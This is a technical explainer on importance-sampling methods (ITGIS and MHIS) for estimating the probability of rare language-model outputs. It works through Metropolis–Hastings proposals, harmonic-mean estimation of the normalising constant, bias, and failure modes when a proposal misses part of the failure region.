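Under p, both probabilities are 0.001, and the score is 0.002b. By symmetry, every other token has the same score. Equal scores cancel, so the average gradients don't favor any token, and q stays equal to p. ITGIS is then naive sampling with extra computation. Its 65,536 inputs contain 0.066 hits on average, and about 94% of runs return an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu often saw zero estimates from ITGIS on the rarest targets in their tests.

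Some tokens turn up more often than others by chance, so the scores from an actual batch are never exactly equal, and the loop might settle on one token. Suppose b = 6T and q already gives "house" a probability of 0.9934 at each of the three positions. The score for "house" is then about 11.92T, while the other tokens score almost nothing. Tilting by exp(11.92) raises a probability of 0.001 to 0.9934, the probability q already gave it, so a proposal that has settled on "house" stays there.

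This proposal typically gives an estimate of about 10^-9, which is the probability of the "house" triple alone and a thousandth of the true value. The samples give little sign of this error. About 98% of them are hits, and practically all the hits have the same weight, (0.001/0.9934)³, or about 1.02 × 10^-9, so their spread would suggest a relative error below 0.1%. The estimator is still unbiased because the other 999 triples remain possible under q. If all 65,536 inputs came from this proposal, about one run in 53 million would contain one of those triples and return an estimate of about 53, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Importance sampling in general has this problem when the proposal misses parts of the failure region.

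How easily the loop settles on one token depends on the temperature and the number of tokens. With b = 6T and 1,000 equally likely tokens, a small chance preference for one token shrinks to about 1% of its size at each update, so a run that starts from zero scores will normally not settle on any token. Small preferences grow by themselves only when 2b/T exceeds the number of equally likely tokens. With 1,000 tokens, that would take an extremely low temperature, but with ten, b = 6T would be enough. A model that slightly favours one of the triples could also make the loop settle on one token.

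Neither better scores nor a different temperature would solve the problem, because it lies in the product form of q. The variance of any independent-token proposal depends on the sum of

10^-18 / (q₁(v) · q₂(v) · q₃(v))

over the 1,000 tokens v, where the three factors are the probabilities of v at the last three positions. This sum is a convex function of the probabilities and treats all tokens alike, so it is smallest when every token has a probability of 0.001 at every position. The best proposal with independent tokens is therefore p itself, and no such proposal can beat naive sampling on this target. The ideal proposal would pick one of the 1,000 tokens at random and put it in all three places. Every sample would then be a hit with a weight of exactly 10^-6, but the three positions would no longer be independent.

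## How does MHIS search over whole token sequences?

MHIS can link the three positions because it tilts whole inputs instead of single tokens. The score is the target logit itself, so the proposal distribution is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T) / Z.

As before, Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This q can favour a combination of tokens without favouring any of them separately. In the example with three matching tokens, suppose each matching pair again raises the target logit by 6T. A matching triple contains three pairs and scores 18T, so tilting multiplies its probability by e^18, about 66 million, before rescaling. The 1,000 triples make up a millionth of p but 97% of q, and they are equally likely under q. Four independent draws from q would give a relative error below 10%, whereas no proposal with independent tokens can beat naive sampling on this target.

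Sampling directly from q is infeasible. Drawing the first token requires its probability under q, which depends on how the model scores every possible continuation. Computing Z requires a sum over every possible input, which is as infeasible as computing P that way. But for any particular x, a single forward pass gives p(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T). One can therefore compute the ratio of two inputs' probabilities under q without knowing either probability, and this ratio is all the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm needs about q.

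### The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each item depends only on the one before it. Here the items are inputs. Under mild conditions, the share of steps that a long chain spends at each input approaches a fixed distribution, called the chain's stationary distribution, regardless of where the chain started. Metropolis–Hastings builds a chain whose stationary distribution is q.

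It starts from a move rule, which suggests a next input x′ given the current input x. Write m(x→x′) for the probability of that suggestion. The algorithm then accepts the suggestion with probability min(1, r), where

r = [q(x′) · m(x′→x)] / [q(x) · m(x→x′)].

If it rejects x′, the walk stays at x for another step, and x counts again in the record.

To see why this works, suppose the walk is at each input x with probability q(x). The probability that it is at x and moves to x′ in the next step is

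q(x) · m(x→x′) · min(1, r) = the smaller of q(x) · m(x→x′) and q(x′) · m(x′→x).

Swapping x and x′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged. So when inputs are distributed according to q, being at x and moving to x′ is as likely as being at x′ and moving to x, and the distribution remains q after each step.

The simplest case is a move rule that suggests x′ from x as often as x from x′. Then r is just q(x′)/q(x). If x′ is three times as probable as x, the algorithm always accepts a move to x′ and accepts the way back one time in three. Metropolis and colleagues published this symmetric version in 1953 for problems in physics. In 1970 Hastings added the two m terms, which allow almost any move rule, as *Computing Bayes* (2022) recounts. Hastings also pointed out how useful it is that the formula contains only a ratio of probabilities. When x′ differs from x only in having token v instead of u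 at position i,

q(x′)/q(x) = [pᵢ(v)/pᵢ(u)] · exp((Mₜ(x′) − Mₜ(x))/T),

and Z has cancelled. (The importance weights do contain Z, so MHIS has to estimate it separately.)

MHIS gives up independence between samples, since two successive inputs differ in at most one token. *The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm* (Robert, 2015) introduces the algorithm as a way of producing dependent samples.

### One step of the walk

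The acceptance rule gives the right stationary distribution for any move rule that can eventually reach every input, but a poor move rule can make the walk uselessly slow. If MHIS suggested replacement tokens at random from p, nearly all of them would do nothing for the target logit. Wu and Hilton adapted their move rule from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that uses gradients to optimise a prompt by replacing tokens. Wu sets out the procedure, which starts from an input drawn from p and repeats these steps:

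1. Pick one of the k positions at random, each with the same probability.
2. Compute the gradient of the target logit at the current input, and take the entries g(v) for that position.
3. Draw a replacement token v with probability proportional to pᵢ(v) · exp(g(v)/T).
4. Run the model on the new input, forwards and backwards, and compute r.
5. Accept the new input with probability min(1, r). Otherwise keep the old one.

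The third step applies the ITGIS tilt to one position, using the gradient at the current input instead of an average over many inputs. The fourth step needs a backward pass because r contains the probability of the reverse move, which depends on the gradient at the new input.

Suppose T = 1 and the algorithm has picked a position that now holds "horse". Only two other tokens, "house" and "mouse", are possible there. The table gives made-up gradient entries at the current input and at the input after "house" replaces "horse".

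| Token | Probability under p | Gradient entry with "horse" in place | Chance of being drawn | Gradient entry with "house" in place | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 0.5 | 0 | 15.3% | 0 | 37.2% |
| house | 0.3 | 2 | 68.0% | 0 | 22.3% |
| mouse | 0.2 | 1 | 16.7% | 1 | 40.5% |

The first set of chances comes from 0.5 · e⁰ = 0.5, 0.3 · e² = 2.217 and 0.2 · e¹ = 0.544, each divided by their sum, 3.26. Say the draw gives "house". The gradient predicted that the target logit would rise by 2, but the forward pass shows a rise of only 1. Then

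q(x′)/q(x) = (0.3/0.5) · e¹ = 1.63,

and the move rule would suggest the way back with probability 0.372, against 0.680 for the way there. So r = 1.63 · 0.372/0.680 = 0.89, and the algorithm accepts "house" 89% of the time. If the logit had fallen by 1 instead, with the same gradients, r would have been 0.12.

Most of the computation goes into running the model. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues added a quick gradient-based test that discards unpromising suggestions before the model runs on them. This cut the running time by 16.4% on a one-layer transformer, with comparable accuracy.

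### When the gradient is exactly right

There is one situation in which the algorithm never rejects anything. Suppose that, with all the other tokens held fixed, the target logit is linear in the one-hot vector at the chosen position. It then equals a constant plus a(v), where v is the token at that position. The gradient entry for v is a(v), whichever token is there at the moment, so the move rule draws v with probability

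pᵢ(v) · exp(a(v)/T) / S,

where S is the sum of the numerator over all tokens. S is the same before and after the move. For a move from u to v, the ratio of the two suggestion probabilities is therefore

m(x′→x)/m(x→x′) = [pᵢ(u) · exp(a(u)/T)] / [pᵢ(v) · exp(a(v)/T)],

which is exactly the inverse of q(x′)/q(x). The product r is 1, and every move goes through. In the example with "horse", this would have happened if the logit had risen by the predicted 2 and the gradient entries had stayed the same: r = 0.6 · e² · 0.153/0.680 = 1.

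The probabilities pᵢ(v) · exp(a(v)/T)/S are also the probabilities under q of each token at position i, given the rest of the input. Gibbs sampling, an older method, redraws one part of an input from these conditional probabilities. Grathwohl and colleagues note that it generally needs one evaluation of the target for each possible value. Here, that could mean 48,262 forward passes for a single step. The MHIS move rule approximates Gibbs sampling with one backward pass.

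This requires a much weaker form of linearity than the additive logit under which ITGIS loses nothing. The condition applies to one position at a time, and a(v) can depend on the other tokens in any way. The example with matching tokens meets this condition, so MHIS accepts every move there, even though the average gradients gave ITGIS no information.

A trained transformer is not linear in this sense, so the linear approximation has errors, and these alone cause rejections. How much an error matters depends on the temperature, since r contains the logit divided by T. If the actual change in the logit is 1 lower than the change that would give r = 1, with the gradients unchanged, r falls by a factor of 1.2 at T = 5 and of 28 at T = 0.3. Wu and Hilton selected temperatures that span this range.

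### Why other samplers use half the gradient

According to *Score-Repellent Monte Carlo* (2026), gradient-guided samplers for discrete spaces share a template in which the gradient shapes the move rule and a Metropolis–Hastings correction follows. MHIS fits this template, but many of the other samplers divide the gradient by two before taking the exponential, and MHIS does not. The difference comes from how the samplers choose which position to change.

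Gibbs-With-Gradients, the sampler of Grathwohl and colleagues, draws one change from all the single-token changes at every position. Let f be the logarithm of the distribution to be sampled. Grathwohl and colleagues consider a move rule that suggests each change with probability proportional to exp((f(x′) − f(x))/τ). Substituting this into the acceptance ratio gives

r = exp((1 − 2/τ) · (f(x′) − f(x))) · N(x)/N(x′),

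where N(x) is the sum that normalises the suggestions made from x. If one change among many hardly alters the remaining options, N(x) and N(x′) are nearly equal. With full weighting, τ = 1, a move that raises f by 3 is then accepted only e⁻³ = 5% of the time. That seems backwards, but full weighting suggests improvements so often, and their reversals so seldom, that the correction has to throw most of the improvements away. At τ = 2 the exponential disappears and r is close to 1.

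Zanella (2017), in *Informed proposals for local MCMC in discrete spaces*, had reached the same conclusion by a different argument. Without any correction, a sampler that makes small moves with full weighting settles near the square of the intended distribution. Replacing the weights with their square roots fixes this. The square root of exp(f) is exp(f/2), which is why the gradient is halved. Zanella also showed that full weighting is right for large moves, which can go anywhere regardless of the starting point.

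MHIS makes this second kind of move within its chosen position. It picks the position without using the gradient, then draws from the full list of allowed tokens, which is the same whichever token is there now. Halving the gradient would only do harm. For example, a position might have two equally likely tokens, one of which scores 4T more than the other. If the gradient is exact, using all of it moves the walk from the worse token to the better one 98% of the time, compared with 88% for half the gradient. With half the gradient, the algorithm proposes moving from the better token to the worse one 12% of the time and rejects most of these proposals. With the full gradient, it proposes that move 1.8% of the time and never rejects a move.

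MHIS loses the ability to target useful positions. Grathwohl and colleagues illustrate this waste with images of handwritten digits, where a sampler that visits pixels in a fixed order spends most of its time on background that will not change. The problem is more extreme for the "A for … R for …" prompts. Most of their positions are fixed, so under the rule as Wu writes it, about two thirds of the steps replace a token with itself.

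Gibbs-With-Gradients also relies on a linear approximation, and Grathwohl and colleagues bound how much efficiency this loses. For single-token changes, their theorem implies that the sampler keeps at least roughly a fraction e^−L of the efficiency it would have with exact comparisons, where L limits how fast the gradient of f can change between inputs. For a distribution like q, the bound weakens as the tilt gets stronger, because f contains Mₜ(x)/T and halving T doubles L.

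Later samplers change many positions in one step. Rhodes and Gutmann (2022), in *Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces*, and *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (2022) independently proposed the same rule, which draws a token for every position at once using half the gradient. A penalty on distance keeps the input from changing everywhere. For one-hot tokens, this penalty is a factor of exp(−1/ε) for each token changed, where ε is a step size set by the user. Rhodes and Gutmann also built a sampler that uses the full gradient and adds random noise. Zhou and Tan (2025), in *Discrete Hamiltonian-Assisted Metropolis Sampling*, show that this second sampler accepts every move when f is linear in the whole input, whereas the half-gradient rule does not. So there are full-gradient samplers outside MHIS that never reject a move in the linear case, and they can change several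 positions per step.

### Burn-in and slow mixing

Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks in parallel. They discarded the first 1,024 steps of each walk as burn-in, because a walk that starts from p takes time to reach inputs that are likely under q. They kept the next 2,048 steps, which gives 65,536 recorded inputs, the same number as ITGIS draws. Including burn-in, the walks take 98,304 steps in total. In an input of 33 tokens, a walk picks each position about 31 times during burn-in and 62 times afterwards.

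Whether this is enough depends on how quickly the walk moves around q, which statisticians call mixing. When the three matching tokens are at the end of a 33-token input, the walk easily finds its first matching triple, in about 85 steps on average, because once two of the three positions match, the gradient points strongly to the matching token for the third.

Getting from one triple to another takes far longer. To get from "house house house" to "horse horse horse", the walk has to pass through inputs such as "house house horse", which contains one matching pair instead of three and scores 12T less. When the algorithm picks one of the triple's three positions, it breaks the triple only 0.6% of the time, so a walk leaves its triple about once in 1,800 steps. About half the time, it then returns to the same triple. Over the 2,048 recorded steps, a typical walk visits one or two triples, and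 all 32 walks together visit about 50 out of 1,000. This does no harm in this example because the triples are all alike, but it would if some of them accounted for much more of P than others.

Lowering the temperature makes it harder for a walk to cross the low-scoring inputs between triples. If the temperature were 40% lower, each matching pair would be worth 10T and a walk would leave its triple only about once in five million steps, so every walk would spend the whole run in the first triple it found.

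MHIS can have trouble finding the important inputs in the first place. In the version of the "New York" example where neither word helps by itself and ITGIS stalls, the MHIS proposal q works well in theory, since inputs with "New York" make up 69% of it. But the gradient doesn't favor either word until the other is in place, so the walk must first draw one of them by chance, at 1% per attempt, and then pick the other position before it redraws the first. In a 33-token input, this takes about 3,300 steps on average, which is longer than the entire run of 3,072. Nearly three quarters of the walks would finish burn-in without finding the phrase.

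Both examples arise because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an input. Liang, Jia and Zhou (2025), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Discrete Sampling via Parallel Tempering*, criticize gradient-based discrete samplers in general for getting stuck around one local peak when the peaks are far apart. They address this by running several walks at different temperatures and letting the walks swap places.

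MHIS seems to have trouble with real models too, though the evidence doesn't show which kind. Parulekar and Liu often got estimates of zero from MHIS, as they did from ITGIS. When Cao and colleagues moved from the small transformers to GPT-2, the estimates from both MHIS and their faster variant were far from the true values and tended to be too low. They suspect that the walks rarely reached the failure region, and that the recorded inputs were so similar that they were equivalent to very few independent draws.

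## How does MHIS turn the inputs it visits into a probability?

MHIS records 65,536 inputs that come, at least approximately, from q. To estimate P from them, it needs the importance weight of each hit, which follows from the definition of q:

w(x) = p(x)/q(x) = Z · exp(−Mₜ(x)/T).

The forward pass gives Mₜ(x), but Z is unknown. Although Z cancels in the acceptance rule, here it multiplies every weight, so using a value of Z that is twice its true value would double the estimate of P. ITGIS avoids this problem because its q is independent across positions, so normalizing each position takes only a sum over the vocabulary.

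### Estimating Z from the same inputs

Z is the average of exp(Mₜ(x)/T) over p, so one could estimate it with fresh draws from p. To save the extra model calls, Wu and Hilton use the inputs that the walks have already recorded. Rearranging the definition of q gives

q(x) · exp(−Mₜ(x)/T) = p(x)/Z.

Now sum both sides over all inputs. The left side becomes the average of exp(−Mₜ(x)/T) over q, and the right side becomes 1/Z, because p sums to 1. So Z is 1 divided by that average, and the recorded inputs x₁, …, xₙ give the estimate

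Ẑ = n / Σ exp(−Mₜ(xⱼ)/T).

Putting Ẑ into the weights and averaging over the n inputs gives

P̂ = [sum of exp(−Mₜ(xⱼ)/T) over the hits] / [sum of exp(−Mₜ(xⱼ)/T) over all recorded inputs].

Statisticians call this self-normalised importance sampling. The estimate is the hits' share of the total weight, and inputs with lower target logits get more weight. Suppose T = 1 and a very short run records two hits, with target logits of 10 and 9, and two misses, with logits of 4 and 1. The hits have a combined weight of 0.00017 out of a total of 0.386, so the estimate is 0.00044. The miss with a logit of 1 makes up 95% of the total, and without it the estimate would be 21 times higher.

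The formula no longer contains the input distribution p, which affects the estimate only by influencing which inputs the walks visit. Since the acceptance rule uses only ratios of p, MHIS, unlike ITGIS, would work even if p were known only up to a constant factor.

The pseudocode in Wu and Hilton's paper, which Wu repeats, ends with the weight exp(Mₜ(x)/T)/Z. This is q(x)/p(x), the reciprocal of the correct weight in their text, and almost certainly a misprint. In the earlier example with 20 positions, where it takes twelve "a"s to trigger the target, the pseudocode's weight under the tilt to 0.6 would make a hit with exactly twelve count for 3.3 million instead of 3 × 10^-7.

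### The estimate is biased

If Z were known and the draws from q were independent, the estimate would be unbiased. Estimating Z from the same draws removes this guarantee, because the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. In the extreme case of a run with one recorded input, the estimate is 1 if the input is a hit and 0 if it isn't, so its expected value is the hit rate under q. In the example with 20 positions, that rate is 60%, while P is 5.81 × 10^-8.

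More samples reduce the bias. For large n and independent draws, the expected estimate exceeds P by a fraction of P roughly equal to the mean of w(x)² under q, divided by n. The random error shrinks only as 1/√n, so in long runs it is much larger than the bias. With this estimate of Z, the MHIS estimate only approaches P as the number of samples grows, although Parulekar and Liu write that both ITGIS and MHIS can be unbiased in principle. Their statement is correct for ITGIS.

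The ratio always lies between 0 and 1, which rules out estimates like the 53 that ITGIS could return in the example with three matching tokens. It is 0 if the walks never hit and 1 if every recorded input is a hit, however small P is. If the tilt in the 20-position example raised the chance of "a" to 0.99, practically every run would return 1, because Z is estimated from the same draws. With the exact Z, the same tilt typically gives an estimate far below P.

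### A notorious estimator

Ẑ is the harmonic mean of the numbers exp(Mₜ(xⱼ)/T), meaning the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. A harmonic mean is very sensitive to small values. If a thousand numbers equal 100 and one more equals 0.001, their harmonic mean is about 1.

The same estimator appears in Bayesian statistics, where p corresponds to the prior, the distribution of a model's parameters before seeing the data. The factor exp(Mₜ(x)/T) corresponds to the likelihood, which measures how well the parameters explain the data, and q to the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data. Z is then the marginal likelihood, the average of the likelihood over the prior, which statisticians use to compare models. Newton and Raftery (1994), in *Approximate Bayesian Inference with the Weighted Likelihood Bootstrap*, noted that the harmonic mean of the likelihoods in a posterior sample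 converges to this quantity. This estimate takes no extra work once the sample exists, which is also its appeal for MHIS.

The statistician Radford Neal saw immediately that the harmonic mean estimator can fail catastrophically, according to Astro-Informatics' *Harmonic mean estimator*. Neal later called it the worst Monte Carlo method ever. R-bloggers' *Another harmonic mean approximation*, citing Neal, argues that this poor behaviour is easy to explain and is not an abnormality caused by a few freak values in the sample.

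But Z depends on ordinary inputs from p, and a sample from q may contain hardly any. Suppose we replace p with a distribution that draws from p only 1% of the time and otherwise produces inputs with extremely low target logits. P falls to a hundredth of its old value, but the tilt removes nearly all the new inputs, so q hardly changes. The walks visit the same inputs as before, and the estimate stays the same. In theory, a long enough run would include some of the new inputs, and their very large contributions to the denominator would correct the estimate, but a run of realistic length may never include one.

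### How much this costs in a Gaussian model

As a simplified example, suppose the target logit follows a standard normal distribution under p, and the language model outputs the target token whenever this logit exceeds 5. Then P = 2.87 × 10^-7, or one in 3.5 million. Tilting shifts the normal distribution without changing its width, so under q the logit has mean 1/T and standard deviation 1, and Z = exp(1/(2T²)). Suppose also that the draws from q are independent, which is a more favourable case than the real walks.

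Write U(a) for the chance that a standard normal number exceeds a. If Z is known, only the hits contribute error, and

(relative error)² = (1/n) · [ exp(1/T²) · U(5 + 1/T)/P² − 1 ].

The average that estimates 1/Z has its own error:

(relative error)² = (1/n) · [ exp(1/T²) − 1 ].

At T = 0.2, the first bracket is 5.7 and the second is 72 billion. At T = 0.4, they are 200 and 517. The table gives the number of draws needed for a relative error of 10%. Its last column is for the ratio that MHIS computes, whose squared error is roughly the sum of the two.

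| T | Hit rate under q | Draws needed if Z is known | Draws needed to estimate 1/Z | Draws needed for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 3.3 million | 170 | 3.3 million |
| 0.5 | 0.13% | 85,000 | 5,400 | 90,000 |
| 0.43 | 0.37% | 32,000 | 22,000 | 55,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.62% | 20,000 | 52,000 | 72,000 |
| 0.3 | 4.8% | 3,100 | 6.7 million | 6.7 million |
| 0.2 | 50% | 570 | 7.2 trillion | 7.2 trillion |

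With a known Z, the best temperature is just under 0.2, and half the draws are hits. For the ratio, the best temperature is about 0.43, and even at that temperature it takes nearly 100 times as many draws as with a known Z.

The numbers at T = 0.2 are large because q rarely draws inputs with a logit below 0, which contribute half of the denominator's expected value. These inputs make up half of p, but under q they occur once in 3.5 million draws, exactly as often as hits occur under p. Estimating the ratio requires samples of both hits and these inputs, and raising the frequency of hits under q has made these inputs rare.

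The figure of 7.2 trillion exaggerates the error of a typical run, though. At T = 0.2, a run of 65,536 draws usually contains no input with a logit much below 1, which makes the denominator too small and the estimate roughly three or four times too high. That error is serious, but the estimate can still be useful because the quantity ranges over several orders of magnitude. The variance is so large because, in very rare runs, an input with an exceptionally low logit contributes most of the denominator. Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem, which concerns typical accuracy rather than variance, suggests that the denominator needs about exp(12.5) draws, or 270,000.

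### Does it matter on real models?

Wu and Hilton report that the method of estimating Z made little difference in practice, because most of the error came from other steps. They give no figures, but the claim is plausible. Parulekar and Liu often got estimates of zero from MHIS, and a bad Z can't cause these, since the ratio is zero only when there are no hits. Cao and colleagues found that MHIS estimates on GPT-2 tended to be too low, whereas failing to sample ordinary inputs makes the ratio too high. Wu and Hilton also adjusted the raw estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities before scoring their methods. This calibration could remove much of an error that inflated all the estimates by a similar factor.

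They also chose each temperature by the accuracy it gave with this estimate of Z, so they would not have chosen temperatures at which the harmonic mean fails badly. The harmonic mean could therefore limit MHIS indirectly, by forcing it to use a weaker tilt than it otherwise could.

If so, MHIS should tend to have higher tuned temperatures than ITGIS, whose normalising constant Z is known exactly. In the example with 20 positions, the two methods can use the same family of proposals, so they can be compared exactly. With Z known, a temperature of 0.38 gives a 10% error with 386 draws. At that temperature, the ratio would need about 158 million draws for the same error. The ratio's own best temperature is about 0.66, where it needs 17,600 draws.

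Wu and Hilton tuned both methods on three models and eight input distributions, giving 24 settings. MHIS had the higher temperature in 18, the same temperature in two and the lower one in four. If each method were equally likely to have the higher temperature, a split at least this lopsided towards MHIS would occur about 0.2% of the time, although the settings are not fully independent.

The pattern fits the derivation but doesn't prove that the harmonic mean caused it. Walks also mix faster at a higher temperature, so tuning might select higher temperatures for MHIS even if Z were known. The two methods also use different scores, so the same temperature may not produce an equally strong tilt in both.

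A weaker tilt matters most for the rarest targets, because Wu and Hilton tuned on easier ones. Suppose that in the Gaussian model we choose the best temperature for a target with P = 10^-4 and reuse it for one with P = 10^-9. With Z known, that temperature is 0.26, and a run of 65,536 independent draws would contain about 1,000 hits on the rarer target. For the ratio, the best temperature is 0.56, and the same run would contain 0.9 hits on average, so about 41% of runs would return zero. The harmonic mean may therefore contribute to zero estimates by raising the best temperature, even though it can't produce one directly.

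### Better ways to estimate Z

Newton and Raftery had already noted that the instability can be avoided by drawing some of the samples from the prior (here p) and the rest from the posterior (here q). If a tenth of the samples come from p, and each input x is weighted by p(x) divided by its probability under the mixture of the two distributions, no weight can exceed 10.

Bridge sampling also combines draws from p and q. It rests on an identity that holds for any positive function b(x):

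Z = [average of exp(Mₜ(x)/T) · b(x) over p] / [average of b(x) over q].

To see why, write out the average over p. It is the sum of p(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T) · b(x), and p(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T) equals Z · q(x). Choosing b(x) = 1 gives the plain average over p, and b(x) = exp(−Mₜ(x)/T) gives the harmonic mean. Gelman (1994), in *Discussion of the Paper by Newton and Raftery*, pointed out that both can be unstable and suggested a choice halfway between them. Here that is b(x) = exp(−Mₜ(x)/(2T)), which gives

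Z = [average of exp(Mₜ(x)/(2T)) over p] / [average of exp(−Mₜ(x)/(2T)) over q].

In the Gaussian model at T = 0.2, p centres on a logit of 0 and q on a logit of 5. The harmonic mean needs draws from q with logits around 0, and the plain average needs draws from p with logits around 5. Each would take 7.2 trillion draws for a 10% error. With Gelman's choice, the important inputs for both averages have logits around 2.5. Only 0.6% of draws from p have logits that high, and 0.6% of draws from q have logits that low, but about 100,000 draws from each are then enough. Gelman adds that the best possible b(x), which Meng and Wong had worked out, is also straightforward to use.

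Drawing samples from p takes little compute because it needs neither a Markov chain nor a backward pass. The same samples could also be used for every target token, since each forward pass computes all 48,262 logits.

Thermodynamic integration goes from p to q through a series of intermediate temperatures. Friel and Wyse (2011), in *Estimating the model evidence*, review this approach for Bayesian models under the name of power posteriors, alongside the harmonic mean and other methods. Let β = 1/T, and let Z(β) be the normalising constant at that temperature:

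Z(β) = Σ p(x) · exp(β · Mₜ(x)).

Differentiating the logarithm gives

d log Z(β)/dβ = Σ p(x) · exp(β · Mₜ(x)) · Mₜ(x) / Z(β),

which is the average target logit under the tilted distribution with that β. At β = 0 there is no tilt and log Z is 0. So log Z at the final temperature is the area under the curve of the average logit, from β = 0 to β = 1/T. One runs the sampler at several values of β, averages the logit at each and estimates the area from these averages.

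The method works well because it averages logits rather than their exponentials, so a few unusual inputs can't dominate the result. In the Gaussian model, the average logit at β is β. The area under this line from β = 0 to 5 is 12.5, so Z = exp(12.5). About 240 independent draws at each of eleven equally spaced values of β, or 2,600 in total, give Z a relative error of about 10%. The single bridge would take 200,000 draws and the harmonic mean 7.2 trillion. Including the error from the hits, an estimate of P with a 10% error would take about 5,600 draws at T = 0.2, a tenth of the number required for the ratio at its best temperature.

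A real model would give a curved line, so the spacing of the β values would add some error. The walks must also reach the right distribution at every temperature, and the colder ones may get stuck. The parallel tempering that Liang and colleagues use against this problem already runs walks at several temperatures, so it would supply the average logits without extra model calls. But a better estimate of Z only rescales the contributions of the hits the walks found, so the probability of hits they never reached would still be missing.

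## What happens when the proposal misses part of the failure region?

If the proposal q gives some hits zero probability, the estimate is too low on average. ITGIS avoids this bias because its tilt gives every hit some probability. But if that probability is tiny for some hits, nearly every run misses them and gives an estimate that is too low, while a very rare run samples one and gives an estimate that is far too high.

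MHIS can be wrong on average, because its walks start from p and stop after 3,072 steps, whether or not they have mixed. In the version of the "New York" example where neither word helps by itself, P is 10^-4 if the phrase triggers the target. Inputs with the phrase would make up 69% of the record in a fully mixed run. In walks of the actual length, they make up about 40% on average, and MHIS's ratio comes to about 3 × 10^-5. Longer walks would correct this error, but averaging a million runs of the same length would not, because no rare, very high estimates make up for the shortfall.

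### Two routes to the same output

In the earlier example with 20 positions, suppose each position now holds "a" with probability 0.1, "b" with probability 0.1, and some other token otherwise. The model outputs the target token when at least 12 positions hold "a" or at least 12 hold "b". No input can meet both conditions, so P is twice its earlier value, or 1.16 × 10^-7.

Suppose q tilts only towards "a", raising its probability to 0.6 as before. The probabilities of the other tokens shrink in proportion, and that of "b" falls from 0.1 to 0.044. An input with at least twelve "b"s then turns up once in 187 billion draws, compared with once in 17 million under p. At 65,536 draws per run, about one run in three million would contain such an input. The other runs contain only the "a" hits and return about 5.81 × 10^-8, half of P.

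The variance depends on the second moment, the mean of the squared contributions w(x)²h(x) under q. This equals the sum of p(x)w(x) over the failure region. The "a" hits contribute 1.645 × 10^-14, as they did before. For the "b" hits, the sum splits into one factor per position. A "b" has probability 0.1 and multiplies the weight by 2.25, which gives 0.225. The remaining tokens give 0.1 · (1/6) + 0.8 · 2.25 = 1.817. The "b" hits therefore contribute

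Σ C(20, m) · 0.225^m · 1.817^(20−m) for m = 12 to 20,

which comes to 0.27. In naive sampling every weight is 1, so the second moment is simply P, or 1.16 × 10^-7. The tilt is about 2.3 million times worse. A relative error of 10% would take 2 × 10^15 draws, against 860 million for naive sampling.

The rare runs that keep the average correct greatly overestimate P. A "b" hit drawn from this q typically has about five "a"s in its other positions, which gives it a weight of about 25. One such hit in 65,536 draws raises the estimate to more than 3,000 times P. A "b" hit with no "a"s has a weight of 11 million and would produce an estimate of 169.

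ITGIS could arrive at this proposal. Suppose the target logit is the larger of the two counts and T is 0.384, as before. While both letters are equally common under q, each gets a score of 0.5. If "a" becomes slightly more common by chance, it outnumbers "b" in more of the sampled inputs, so the gradient favours it more often. A small lead roughly triples each time ITGIS recalculates the scores. The moving average slows this growth but doesn't stop it. The growth ends when "a" has a score of 1 and "b" has a score of 0, which gives the tilt to 0.6.

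### Why the usual checks give no warning

The problem is hard to detect from the samples alone. The usual error estimate is based on the spread of the sampled contributions. In a typical run, it gives a relative error of 0.8% and a 95% interval from about 5.7 × 10^-8 to 5.9 × 10^-8. The true relative error, which includes the rare runs, is about 1.75 million percent, and nearly all of it comes from hits that are absent from the sample.

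Another common check is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wⱼ)² / Σ wⱼ²,

where the sums run over the sampled hits. It equals the number of hits if they all have the same weight, and it is close to 1 if a single hit dominates. A typical run here has about 39,000 hits and an effective sample size of 13,500, which looks comfortable. If one replaces the sample averages in the formula with exact averages under q, the result is 3 × 10^-9.

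Some people include the misses in both sums, which usually gives an effective sample size below 10. This low value isn't evidence of a missed route, because this version doesn't depend on which inputs are hits. It is just as low in the original example, where "a" is the only route and the estimate is accurate to within 1%.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the sample variance is unreliable in general. If someone keeps sampling until the estimated variance falls below a fixed tolerance, then with high probability they will stop by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however hard the problem is. This result matters mainly in principle, because the bound on that sample size is about 2 × 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1. Chatterjee and Diaconis also expect checks based on estimates of the KL divergence to have similar problems, since those estimates come from the same samples.

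Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest computing the largest weight as a share of the total, averaging it over repeated runs, and accepting the result if the average is below, say, 1%. This check would catch Owen's simulation of the late software project, where one sample held 43% of the total weight. In the two-route example, the largest weight is typically 0.008% of the total, so the run passes. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample, in which samples are drawn uniformly from N points but the distribution of interest puts about half its probability on one point and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Until the sample includes that point, all the weights are equal, so the check can pass with about half of the probability missing. They still expect the check to work in many natural problems.

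*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports the same failure in an experiment estimating the probability of a two-dimensional event that could happen in two ways. The experiment used the cross-entropy method, which adapts a proposal to bring it closer to q* in KL divergence. With a single normal distribution as the proposal, the method found only one of the two ways. Its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, yet the apparent relative error stayed below 5% for all but the rarest events. A mixture of two normal distributions performed well.

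### When theory recommends a bad tilt

A careful choice of tilt doesn't rule out such failures. A standard recipe based on large deviations theory, which studies how rare events happen, tilts p towards the most likely way for the event to occur. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, constructed cases where this recipe provably performs badly. As the event gets rarer, the variance in some cases falls more slowly than that of naive sampling, and in others it grows or is infinite. In all their examples, the event can happen in more than one way. For a language model with inputs of fixed length, the variance of a tilted proposal must be finite, because there are finitely many inputs and each has a finite weight, but it can still be enormous, as the two-route example shows.

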